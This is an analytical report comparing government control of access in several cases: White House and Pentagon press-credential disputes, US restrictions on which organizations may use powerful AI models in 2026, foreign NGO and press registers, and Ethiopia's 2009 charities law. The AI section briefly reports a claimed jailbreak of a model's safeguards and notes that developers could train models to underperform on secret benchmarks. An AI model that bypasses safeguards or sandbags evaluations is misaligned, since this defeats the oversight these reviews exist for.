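More than a thousand journalists have a "hard pass", which admits them to the White House press areas. The Oval Office and Air Force One cannot hold them all, so a pool of 13 to 32 journalists accompanies the president there and shares its reports with the rest. For decades the White House Correspondents' Association, a private body, chose the pool's members, and it gave the AP two of the 13 core places. Two weeks after excluding the AP, the White House took over the selection. Officials also kept the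 agency out of larger events in the East Room, although it had signed up for them in the usual way.

The AP sued over viewpoint discrimination, the American legal term for the government treating people worse because of the opinions they express. Admitting only reporters who write "Gulf of America" is viewpoint discrimination, while limiting a small room to 13 reporters or using a rota is not. Officials usually deny excluding people for their views, but here they stated that motive publicly.

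In February, Judge Trevor McFadden refused to issue an emergency order against the White House's ban on the Associated Press (AP), though he said the ban "seems pretty clearly viewpoint discrimination", according to *Associated Press v. Budowich* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. On 8 April he ordered the White House to stop excluding the AP over its viewpoint, but left officials free to exclude it for other reasons or to admit no journalists at all.

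Six days later officials again kept the AP out of the Oval Office. The next day the White House abolished the pool place reserved for news agencies and announced that an outlet's views would not affect its eligibility. McFadden declined to intervene because the new policy was neutral on its face, but he suggested that a pattern of exclusions could still raise legal concerns, according to Straight Arrow News' *Judge won't enforce Oval Office access for the AP*. An order like McFadden's is hard to enforce against an official who still dislikes an outlet but no longer says so.

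### Why two appeal judges sided with the White House

On 6 June 2025, in *Associated Press v. Budowich*, the D.C. Circuit suspended McFadden's order by two votes to one, except for the East Room. Writing for the majority, Judge Neomi Rao, joined by Judge Gregory Katsas, first rejected the government's claim that courts could not decide the case, then considered what kind of place the Oval Office is.

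American free-speech law classifies government property by how far the government has opened it to private speech. Almost anyone may speak in a park. Officials may limit who enters a nonpublic forum, which is a place they open selectively, but they may not choose by viewpoint. Other government property is not a forum at all, and Rao held that officials may choose by viewpoint there. She classified the White House briefing room as a nonpublic forum and the Oval Office as not a forum.

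Rao reasoned that journalists in the Oval Office mostly watch, which is a step towards speech rather than speech itself. They do send out reports from the room, she said, but they could send them from anywhere. Only about one in a hundred pass holders fits inside. The AP had conceded that a president may choose interviewers for their opinions, and may even replace the pool with a new one chosen on that basis. Rao saw no real difference between those choices and this one. She added that a president who had to be neutral might decide to admit nobody.

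The AP also claimed that the White House was punishing it for its speech. Rao answered that losing a place in the room was too slight a harm to support that claim, and was more like not getting an interview than losing a job or a business licence.

Judge Cornelia Pillard, dissenting, thought that whatever the type of room, the government may not withdraw a benefit because of what the recipient says elsewhere with its own resources. She relied on a 2013 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups it funded to fight AIDS to adopt its opposition to prostitution. The AP had not disrupted anything in the Oval Office, and no earlier president had removed an outlet from the pool for its views, even during Watergate.

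The disagreement is over whether a place in the pool is more like an interview or a press pass. Rao's comparison with interviews has some force, and she could fairly say that the Correspondents' Association had favoured established outlets. But an interview mainly benefits the journalist who gets it, while the pool reports for everyone who could not fit into the room. A president who picks pool members by their opinions therefore also influences what other outlets can report. Rao's rule also gives officials the most freedom to play favourites where places are scarcest, which is where the UN Human Rights Committee requires objective criteria.

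In July 2025 the full appeals court left the suspension in place, with no noted dissent from its 11 active judges, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Appeals court lets White House exclude Associated Press*. The court scheduled argument on the appeal itself for 24 November 2025, according to a brief by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2025). More than a year later it had still not ruled, so the appeal judges' statements so far are provisional.

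### The Pentagon's credential rules

In October 2025 the Defense Department, under Pete Hegseth, told reporters to sign an acknowledgement of new rules or give up their building passes. The rules let officials treat journalists as "security risks", according to *Pentagon's Escort Policy for Journalists Temporarily Reinstated By Court* (Cobb, 2026). Asking military staff for information that the department had not approved for release could count against a reporter, even if it was not classified.

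Most of the Pentagon press corps handed in their badges instead of signing. ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC refused, and so did Fox News, where Hegseth used to work. The department then gave credentials to a new group of mostly right-wing outlets, including The Gateway Pundit and LindellTV. These were private businesses, unlike China's official associations in Geneva, but they too filled places that more critical groups would otherwise have had.

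*The New York Times* sued late in 2025, arguing that the policy violated freedom of speech and the right to due process, which requires fair procedures and rules that people can understand. A rule is too vague if people cannot know in advance what would break it, because officials can then decide afterwards whom to punish. For example, a reporter who calls a colonel to ask why a new ship is late cannot tell whether officials will treat the call as an ordinary question or an attempt to get unapproved information, and those officials may be responsible for the delay.

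On 20 March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman ruled for the newspaper on both grounds and ordered the department to restore access. The department soon issued a replacement policy and closed the Correspondents' Corridor, where reporters had their desks. It promised to provide a new workspace in an annex later and required an escort for every journalist in the building (Blackburn 2026, *Federal appeals court allows Pentagon to temporarily require escorts for journalists*). On 9 April Friedman found that the department was violating his order. He wrote that it had used "slightly different language" but was still infringing the reporters' rights.

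The department says it is preventing leaks. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that unescorted access had led to regular disclosure of "sensitive and classified national defense information", and that such disclosures had fallen since the new policy, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon can require reporters to be escorted during appeal process, judges rule* (2026). A military headquarters has secrets worth protecting, and some leaks can get people killed. But Parnell gave no figures, and disclosures would also fall if staff had stopped talking to reporters about embarrassing matters as well as dangerous ones.

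On 27 April an appeals panel voted two to one to suspend Friedman's April decision while the government appealed. The majority, Justin Walker, a Trump nominee, and Bradley Garcia, a Biden nominee, thought the department would probably succeed in showing that the escort requirement was lawful. An escort rule is easier to defend than the original policy because it applies to every reporter, whatever they write. J. Michelle Childs, another Biden nominee, dissented, saying that reporters can hardly speak candidly with staff "with an escort looming over their shoulders".

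The newspaper sued again in May and won an injunction in June. On 16 July the appeals court suspended that injunction too, again by two votes to one (CBS News, *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*). At the hearing on 16 November, one judge told the government that it had "dressed this wolf up in sheep's clothing" (Dreid 2026, *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'*). The remark suggests that at least one judge doubted whether the escort rule was really a new policy, but the court had not announced a decision by early December.

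### The White House ban of September 2026

On 18 September 2026 Trump announced on social media that he was banning CNN, MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) and Politico from the White House. More than 70 of their journalists lost access. He first complained of "fake news" and only later said the outlets endangered national security.

The three outlets sued the following Monday. Judge Kelly, whom Trump had nominated and who had ruled for Acosta in 2018, heard the case on Wednesday and overnight ordered the White House to restore their passes for 14 days. He found that officials had probably denied the journalists due process. The White House had sent the outlets letters about objectionable reporting, a standard Kelly called "so vague it hardly does the trick", according to The Korea Times' *CNN, MS NOW and Politico back at White House* (2026).

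The evidence for the government's security argument was weak. The Justice Department cited reporting on American missile stockpiles, which might conceivably help an enemy. It also cited reporting on the construction of Trump's ballroom and on turnout at a Republican convention, according to Asianet Newsable's *White House Restores CNN, MS NOW and Politico Access*. Kelly found nothing in the record to suggest that national security had motivated the ban.

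On 13 October Kelly extended the protection until the case is decided and added free speech as a ground for it. Trump had said in public that he disliked the coverage, so Kelly concluded that the ban was viewpoint discrimination. He also found it severe enough to deter an ordinary reporter from reporting as before, according to KJZZ's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House* (2026). The AP had failed on a similar point because it had lost only its privileged access, whereas CNN, MS NOW and Politico had lost access to press areas that their competitors could still use, areas to which *Sherrill* applies. The government said the next day that it would appeal, and the White House said the outlets could report "from directly outside".

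The three outlets had won their first court order within days of suing. More than 50 news organizations supported them in court, according to the National Newspaper Association (2026). CNN is one of the five networks that share television coverage of the president, and the other four suspended pooled coverage until it could return. No pool cameras therefore filmed China's leader, Xi Jinping, arriving at the White House on 24 September. A president who wants to be on television has a reason to avoid losing that coverage, but the suspension also deprived viewers of the pictures.

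### What journalists lost while they sued

The order of 13 October left open who may enter the Oval Office. About two weeks later, the three outlets told Kelly that the White House was still keeping them out of the pool there and on Air Force One, according to Boston 25 News' *CNN, MSNOW and Politico ask court to make Trump access order permanent*. CNN kept doing its share of the pool's other work. The AP can still use the briefing room, but it gets fewer chances to question the president than before, and it told the court that the exclusion was costing it money. At the Pentagon, reporters lost their desks and the chance to talk to staff without an escort listening.

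Kelly doubted how much the public loses when one outlet replaces another in the pool. At a hearing on 2 December he said people would still get the pictures and the accounts, and that "it really doesn't matter who the distinct people in the pool are", according to IBTimes UK's *'Severe Retaliation'*. For a photograph of a signing ceremony he is probably right. Who is in the pool matters more when the president takes questions, because the reporters in the room decide what to ask. If journalists know they could lose their place over critical coverage, that may also affect what the remaining pool members write.

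The outlets' lawyer, Theodore Boutrous, told Kelly that his clients were claiming a right to take part in "the overall communication in these spaces", not an unrestricted chance to question the president. This claim counters Rao's point that journalists in the Oval Office only watch. The government asked Kelly to wait for the appeals court's ruling in the AP case, and he ended the hearing without a decision.

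## United States: government-approved users of restricted AI models in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration, already deciding which reporters could enter its buildings, began to influence who could use the strongest American AI models. It objected when one company wanted to add users to a restricted model. In June it forced that company to withdraw two models, then approved more than a hundred organizations to use one of them again. It also persuaded a second company to release a new model first to a small group of customers known to the government. Most of these restrictions ended within weeks. In August the White House finished a framework for future releases but did not publish it.

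### Anthropic's first users

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Mythos in early April. The model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. In testing it had discovered thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release, so it initially chose about 50 organizations itself and let them use the model to test their own systems under a programme called Project Glasswing.

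On the day of the announcement, a small group in a private online forum got access to Mythos, a restricted model, without permission.

Anthropic then planned to add about 70 organizations, for a total of about 120. The White House told the company it disagreed because it feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing down the government's own work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic intelligence, was already using Mythos. The concern about computing power was unrelated to whether the new users could be trusted and would have applied equally to a bank, a university or a newspaper.

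The objection limited the number of firms only briefly. By early June, about 200 had access to Mythos, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after talks on military use of its models broke down. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Meanwhile, the White House was drafting a measure that would let government agencies use Anthropic's models despite the label.

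### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an order that made the selection of users partly a government task. The text, in the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, which would work like this:

1. The director of the NSA decides whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model", using classified benchmarks.
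2. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, in order to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

This section of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, secured that limit because he thought licensing would favour the biggest companies, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The preview period had reportedly been 90 days before companies lobbied against it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted that it was the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating models before release.

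The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so an organization that officials kept off a list of trusted partners would have to sue under some other law.

The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help certain users get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It lists federal agencies, state and local authorities, and organizations that run essential services, such as rural hospitals, small banks and utilities. It does not mention newsrooms, universities, courts, legislatures or advocacy groups. A state court might qualify as a state authority that needs to protect its computers, but nothing in the order supports giving it a model to examine the government's conduct.

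### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos-class technology. Safeguards kept it from answering certain questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and a weaker model handled those questions instead. Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards, was available only to selected institutions.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Breaking the rule would bring financial and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The research firm Gartner noted that no government had previously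 blocked a model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, meaning get around its safeguards. The administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the warnings came from Amazon and other companies. American officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

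Anthropic answered the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the jailbreak was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic acknowledged that no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody will ever bypass, but argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no company could release a new one.

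Some independent experts partly agreed with Anthropic, which had billions of dollars at stake. Joe Levy, head of the security firm Sophos, and other professionals signed an open letter saying that the Mythos models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. If they were right, blocking the models took a useful tool from defenders while attackers could still use other models.

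Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### An export licence for one company

US export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sending certain goods, software and technology abroad, or for sharing some technology with foreigners in the US. The June directive was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that specified exports need a licence. This is fast because officials don't have to write an industry-wide rule first.

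Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that covers items at risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considered the use of these powers unprecedented in several ways:

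- *What the department controlled.* Earlier measures had dealt with a model's source code or its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could copy. The letter appeared to control the model itself. The law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter did not identify one.
- *What counted as an export.* In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department's export bureau had advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill to give the bureau power over remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that it did not already have that power.
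- *Who the letter covered.* The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere, whatever they were doing.

If a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarize a contract, the model stays on a server and she receives only the summary. Under the bureau's earlier advice, this would not count as exporting the model, but under the June letter Anthropic would have needed a licence to answer her.

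Mayer Brown accepted that the reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. It also suggested that the department make its controls more predictable by publishing the technical thresholds that make a model subject to them.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it needed to build and run its platform, and that the government had exceeded its statutory powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions a week later and Legion dropped the case, so no judge decided whether the letter was lawful. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off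 a commercial service "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### Two lists on one day

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. An annex to his letter listed them, and they and their foreign employees no longer needed a licence. More than 100 American institutions were on the list, including major companies and government agencies. Many were Fortune 500 companies, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). A listed organization could therefore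 lose access without doing anything wrong.

Selected users regained access to the stronger model while the public was still waiting for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group at the request of two White House offices, which handle cybersecurity and science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI rated the strongest version of the model below its highest level of cyber risk. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, that version found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

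Quartz (2026) reported that access would go first to 20 partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The company used softer language in public, saying that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it supplied names and officials gave feedback. None of these accounts shows whether officials rejected any customer.

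OpenAI cooperated but said such arrangements should not become the "long-term default" because they kept the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders who needed them.

### Who was on the lists

Semafor, Reuters and Bloomberg reported on Lutnick's letter but described the recipients only by type. Anthropic called them "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". The reports on OpenAI's preview do not name its 20 partners either, so it is unknown whether either list included a newsroom, NGO, university, court or legislature.

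Judging by the descriptions, probably no one was put on a list to oversee the government. A university hospital or a nonprofit that maintains widely used software could still count as an infrastructure provider or a cyber defender, and Reuters' phrase "companies and institutions" would cover both. No foreign watchdog was on the Mythos list, because every institution on it was American.

Losing Fable 5 probably mattered more to most watchdogs than not getting Mythos 5. Few newsrooms need a model that attacks computer networks, but many could use a strong general model to read thousands of leaked documents. Everyone lost access to Fable 5 from 12 June until 1 July, including anyone who relied on it for such work.

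There were no published criteria for deciding which organizations were on the lists. The order gives general aims, but a regional power company could not tell from the order whether it qualified or why officials had left it out. Critics told Fortune that the lack of criteria and appeals let the government discriminate between companies. Under *Sherrill v. Knight*, the White House must give reporters written reasons if it refuses them a press pass, but the trusted-partner arrangements had no such requirement. An organization might not know that it had been refused, because it could not tell whether the developer had put its name forward.

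### Was participation voluntary?

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 became available to the public worldwide the next day. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos access to more organizations, including foreign ones, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

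OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the limited preview began. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested it, and OpenAI's technical experts had stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman said there had been a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026).

*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source as saying that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the 2 June order, which rules out mandatory licensing.

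That describes the order accurately, and OpenAI also called its own participation voluntary, but Anthropic had received a binding directive backed by penalties. OpenAI began discussing its release with the administration before that directive, so the talks were not simply a reaction to it. But by the time it launched GPT-5.6, OpenAI had seen the government remove a competitor's models from the market after a request to pause had failed. A company in that position might well agree to a request it could legally refuse.

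Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the United States had an informal licensing system with no consistent rules. This was a sharp change for an administration that, on its first day in office, had rescinded a requirement that AI companies give the government their safety test results.

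Other critics thought any restriction was a mistake. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). He repeated the warning in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6. Chatham House, a British research institute, objected to the effect on allies. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, and the EU lost it days later. Foreign cyber defenders and government AI safety institutes also lost access, although their testing could have shown how dangerous the models were.

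The government's strongest argument is that somebody had to limit access. Anthropic had thought Mythos too dangerous to sell openly, and even its small programme had let in unauthorized users. A company that wants more customers may underestimate how serious a jailbreak is, and it may not know which partners have links to foreign intelligence services. The Commerce Department pointed out that it had resolved its concerns about Mythos 5 in two weeks. These reasons justify giving officials a say over a model with dangerous hacking abilities, but they do not explain why the criteria had to be secret.

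The available evidence does not show that the administration restricted Anthropic to punish it for its dispute with the Pentagon. Officials gave security reasons, and they also restricted OpenAI, which the Pentagon had not labelled a supply-chain risk. Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI a request, but the official's claim that Anthropic had declined to pause would, if true, explain much of the difference.

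### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a programme to find and fix software vulnerabilities with the private sector. CNBC, citing one anonymous person, reported that it would also decide which companies could use new AI models. In the same report, which ChinaTechNews.com reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), one person also said that developers would need explicit government approval for the partners in future releases, which left the future of Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, in doubt.

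The White House told CNBC that it did not approve AI releases. The June order also gives its cybersecurity clearinghouse the narrower job of coordinating the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, and covers the choice of trusted partners in a different section. Quartz (2026) repeated the claim about approvals but relied on CNBC, so it is not a second confirmation.

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework on time. The framework was not classified, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

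One reason to classify the benchmarks is that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. That argument does not apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners, if the framework contains any. The secrecy also favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers, who release models for anyone to download, had largely missed the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

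The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then companies were competing for early access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that membership of the "trusted partner" programme might be one of "the hottest tickets in corporate America".

### Developments to December

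By early November a White House office had asked the centre that tests AI models for the Commerce Department to report to it informally, two former officials told the Associated Press (published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*). Some critics feared that the White House would politicize the centre's decisions or suppress its findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

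The centre's tests came before the public release of GPT-5.6. If the centre publishes nothing and answers informally to the White House, outsiders cannot check whether a restriction on access is based on a test result.

In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a general rule on remote access to computing power, which does not cover AI models. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Unlike the June letter to Anthropic, the rule has a published threshold and a defined group of countries. It does not settle whether answering a foreigner's question with an American model counts as an export.

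On 3 December officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the companies that had signed a White House accord on AI, to discuss how to carry it out. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The commitments the White House announced cover how companies control and audit their own models, but do not address which organizations may use restricted ones.

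## What the cases share: mechanisms and measured effects

The trusted-partner lists for American AI models have no published criteria, no fixed term and no route of appeal. Most of the press and NGO systems have at least one of the three. The Hungarian row below covers the 2017 register, not the investigating office that came later.

| Case | Who decides | Criteria | Term and renewal | Reasons given | Appeal | Penalty |
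|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: foreign-agent register | Justice ministry | Published, but cover almost anyone | No end date | Published with the entry | Courts, after listing; rarely succeeds | Fines, then up to two years in prison |
| Nicaragua: closure of non-profits | Interior ministry | Published, vague | Until closure | Often unfiled accounts | Unclear | Closure, sometimes loss of property |
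| Georgia: consent for grants | Government | "The state's interests" | Each grant separately | No detailed reasons required | Unclear | Up to six years in prison |
| Hungary: 2017 register | Courts, on the NGO's own notice | Exact income threshold | Until income stays below it for a year | Automatic | EU judges ruled against the law in 2020 | Fines; dissolution possible |
| India: foreign-money certificate | Home ministry | Published; include officials' predictions | Five years | In writing, with exceptions | High Court after cancellation; none after refused renewal | No foreign money; prison for breaches |
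| China: press card | Employer, then press authorities | Published; include support for the party | Five years, with a yearly check | Employers need give none | None in the 2009 rules | Fines; five-year bar after revocation |
| UN: consultative status | 19 governments recommend, ECOSOC decides | Published, loosely applied | Until withdrawn | None for a delay | Only if a member state takes up the case | No access to meetings |
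| US: press passes | White House or Pentagon | Courts require them; officials have rewritten them | Until withdrawn | In writing, for White House passes | Federal courts | Loss of access; reporting stays lawful |
| US: restricted AI models | Developer and government | Not published | Officials may change the list at any time | None required | None in the order | No early access |

Published criteria offer limited protection, since Russia, Georgia and China all have them. A duty to explain a decision to someone who can overrule it protects people more. India's government must hear an NGO before it cancels a certificate, and the White House must tell a reporter which facts it is relying on. Both duties take a long time to enforce, but they give the NGO or reporter something specific to contest.

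### How officials use the rules

*Vague grounds* appear in nearly every case. Russia's "foreign influence in other forms" and the Pentagon's "security risks" both let officials decide afterwards who has broken the rule. Hungary's 2017 register had a clearer rule, because an NGO could tell from its accounts whether it had reached the income threshold. EU judges still rejected the register because such a threshold has little to do with political influence.

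*Scope* tends to widen. Russia's rules first covered foreign-funded NGOs and, within ten years, anyone under foreign influence. Georgia first required disclosure and in under two years made unapproved grants punishable by prison. Hungary is a partial exception. It repealed its register after the EU judgment but then tried other measures, until a new majority abolished the investigating office. Access to Anthropic's Mythos also widened, from about 50 organizations to about 200 in two months.

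*Renewal* gives an authority leverage without requiring it to accuse anyone. Indian NGOs must renew their permits every five years and Chinese journalists every year. Russia, Nicaragua and the Hungarian register did not use renewal, because nobody there had a permit that expired. The Russian ministry instead gets leverage by refusing to remove a status that people want to lose.

*Delay* can replace refusal wherever people need permission first. The Dalit network waited fifteen years at the UN, and Georgian officials were still considering 35 grants when they reported having rejected only ten. Russia, Nicaragua and the Hungarian register also lack this mechanism, because officials there act against people and groups that are already working. In China, an editor can produce the same result by never applying for a reporter's press card.

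*Stigma* as a legal instrument is less common than the attention to Russia suggests. Russia and Hungary both required groups to label themselves, and Hungary's investigating office later accused people in its reports. Georgia has two registers that few joined. India, China, the UN committee and the American systems attach no label.

*Loyal replacements* are easiest to see where places are limited, as at the Human Rights Council and in the Pentagon press corps. Governments can also favour supporters with money, as Russia does through grants and Orbán's government did through state advertising. Nothing comparable stands out in the Nicaraguan or Indian cases, and Georgia plans to close the agency that funds NGOs from the state budget. Outsiders cannot check whether the American AI lists include loyal replacements, because officials have not published the names.

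*Self-censorship* is the hardest mechanism to document because unwritten articles leave no record. Diplomatic Courier's *Russia's Media Swaps Political Opposition for Entertainment* compares what Russian outlets published before and after the foreign-agent law was extended to the media. Outlets not labelled foreign agents cut their coverage of the opposition and ran much more on foreign media and culture, as well as more openly pro-Putin items, including stories about the president's new puppies. Labelled outlets published more controversial reporting, apparently because they had little left to lose. The comparison cannot separate the effect of fear of the label from that of other pressure on Russian newsrooms.

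The reporting duties do not silence everyone either. Apakhonchich, who is on the Russian register, asked Instagram followers for one word each and planned to write a compulsory report to the ministry from those words, according to OVD-Info.

For Hungary, there is only Advocate General Kokott's view of the law's likely effects, and for the AI case there is no good evidence yet.

### Does the label change what readers think?

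A label can only affect readers who know it exists. In 2021, 65% of Russians did not know that the state kept a register of "foreign agent" media, according to a survey by the Levada Center, a Russian polling organization, reported in Meduza's *Polling shows that Russians just don't care about 'foreign agent' designations* (2021).

In November 2023, 36% of respondents told the Levada Center that their attitude to someone would get worse if that person received "foreign agent" status, up from 26% in 2021. Only 4% said it would improve. The negative answer was most common among people aged 55 or over (45%) and those who trust television news (42%). These groups are probably not the main audience of independent online outlets, so such outlets may lose fewer readers than the national figure suggests.

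In an October 2025 survey by the state pollster VCIOM, 30% of respondents said the term stirred negative emotions, according to the state news agency TASS. Asked for examples, people mostly named artists and bloggers, most often the entertainer Maxim Galkin (28%). Few thought of organizations. An NGO may therefore suffer less from public hostility than from partners, landlords and donors who know what the law says.

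Experiments that show people the same story with and without a label are better evidence than polls, which record what people say they would feel. The closest such experiments tested labels on social media platforms. In a preregistered American experiment, tags like those Twitter used for state-affiliated media did not change belief in false claims from state outlets, seemingly because participants rarely noticed the tags. Fact-checking labels did reduce belief.

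YouTube's funding labels identify outlets that a government funds but don't indicate whether a video is accurate. Any effect therefore depends on what viewers already think of that government and of state-funded news. Much the same should hold for Russia's notice, which gives no information about accuracy and little about who paid. But the notice's oversized type is hard to miss, and it reminds readers of legal risks that a Twitter tag never carried. The American result is therefore weak evidence that the Russian label is harmless.

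### Ethiopia's 10 per cent rule

Ethiopia offers something that the other cases mostly lack, a restriction that a government imposed and a later one lifted.

In the May 2005 election, Ethiopia's ruling coalition lost more than 100 seats in parliament and almost all of the capital, Addis Ababa. Protests over the count followed, and an estimated 193 civilians died. *The Impact of the CSO Proclamation on the Human Rights Council* (2011), a report by HRCO, an Ethiopian group that monitors abuses, describes the killings and mass arrests. The authorities blamed journalists, human rights activists and the opposition for the unrest, and detained some of HRCO's staff on charges that included treason.

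In February 2009 Ethiopia enacted a law on charities and societies that reserved seven subjects for groups that Ethiopians wholly controlled and that received no more than 10% of their funds from abroad. The subjects were human rights, democratization, the rule of law, conflict resolution, gender, children's rights and the rights of disabled people. A women's legal aid group with a budget of one million birr could therefore take at most 100,000 from foreign donors and had to raise the rest in Ethiopia, where few people or companies gave to such causes. ICNL read one clause more generously, as limiting the foreign money a group used, not the amount it received.

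The law also affected groups that met the limit:

- They could spend no more than 30% of their budget on administration.
- They needed the regulator's permission for any activity that raised income, and it had no deadline for answering.
- Its staff could enter their offices without a warrant and take original documents.
- They had 15 days to appeal against its decisions.

About 120 rights groups had to choose between working on human rights and keeping their foreign donors. HRCO chose human rights work and cut its staff by 80%. The regulator had said re-registration would take four hours, but it took HRCO forty days. The regulator also made HRCO drop "Ethiopian" from the name it had spent almost twenty years establishing, because it no longer had enough branches to count as a national organization.

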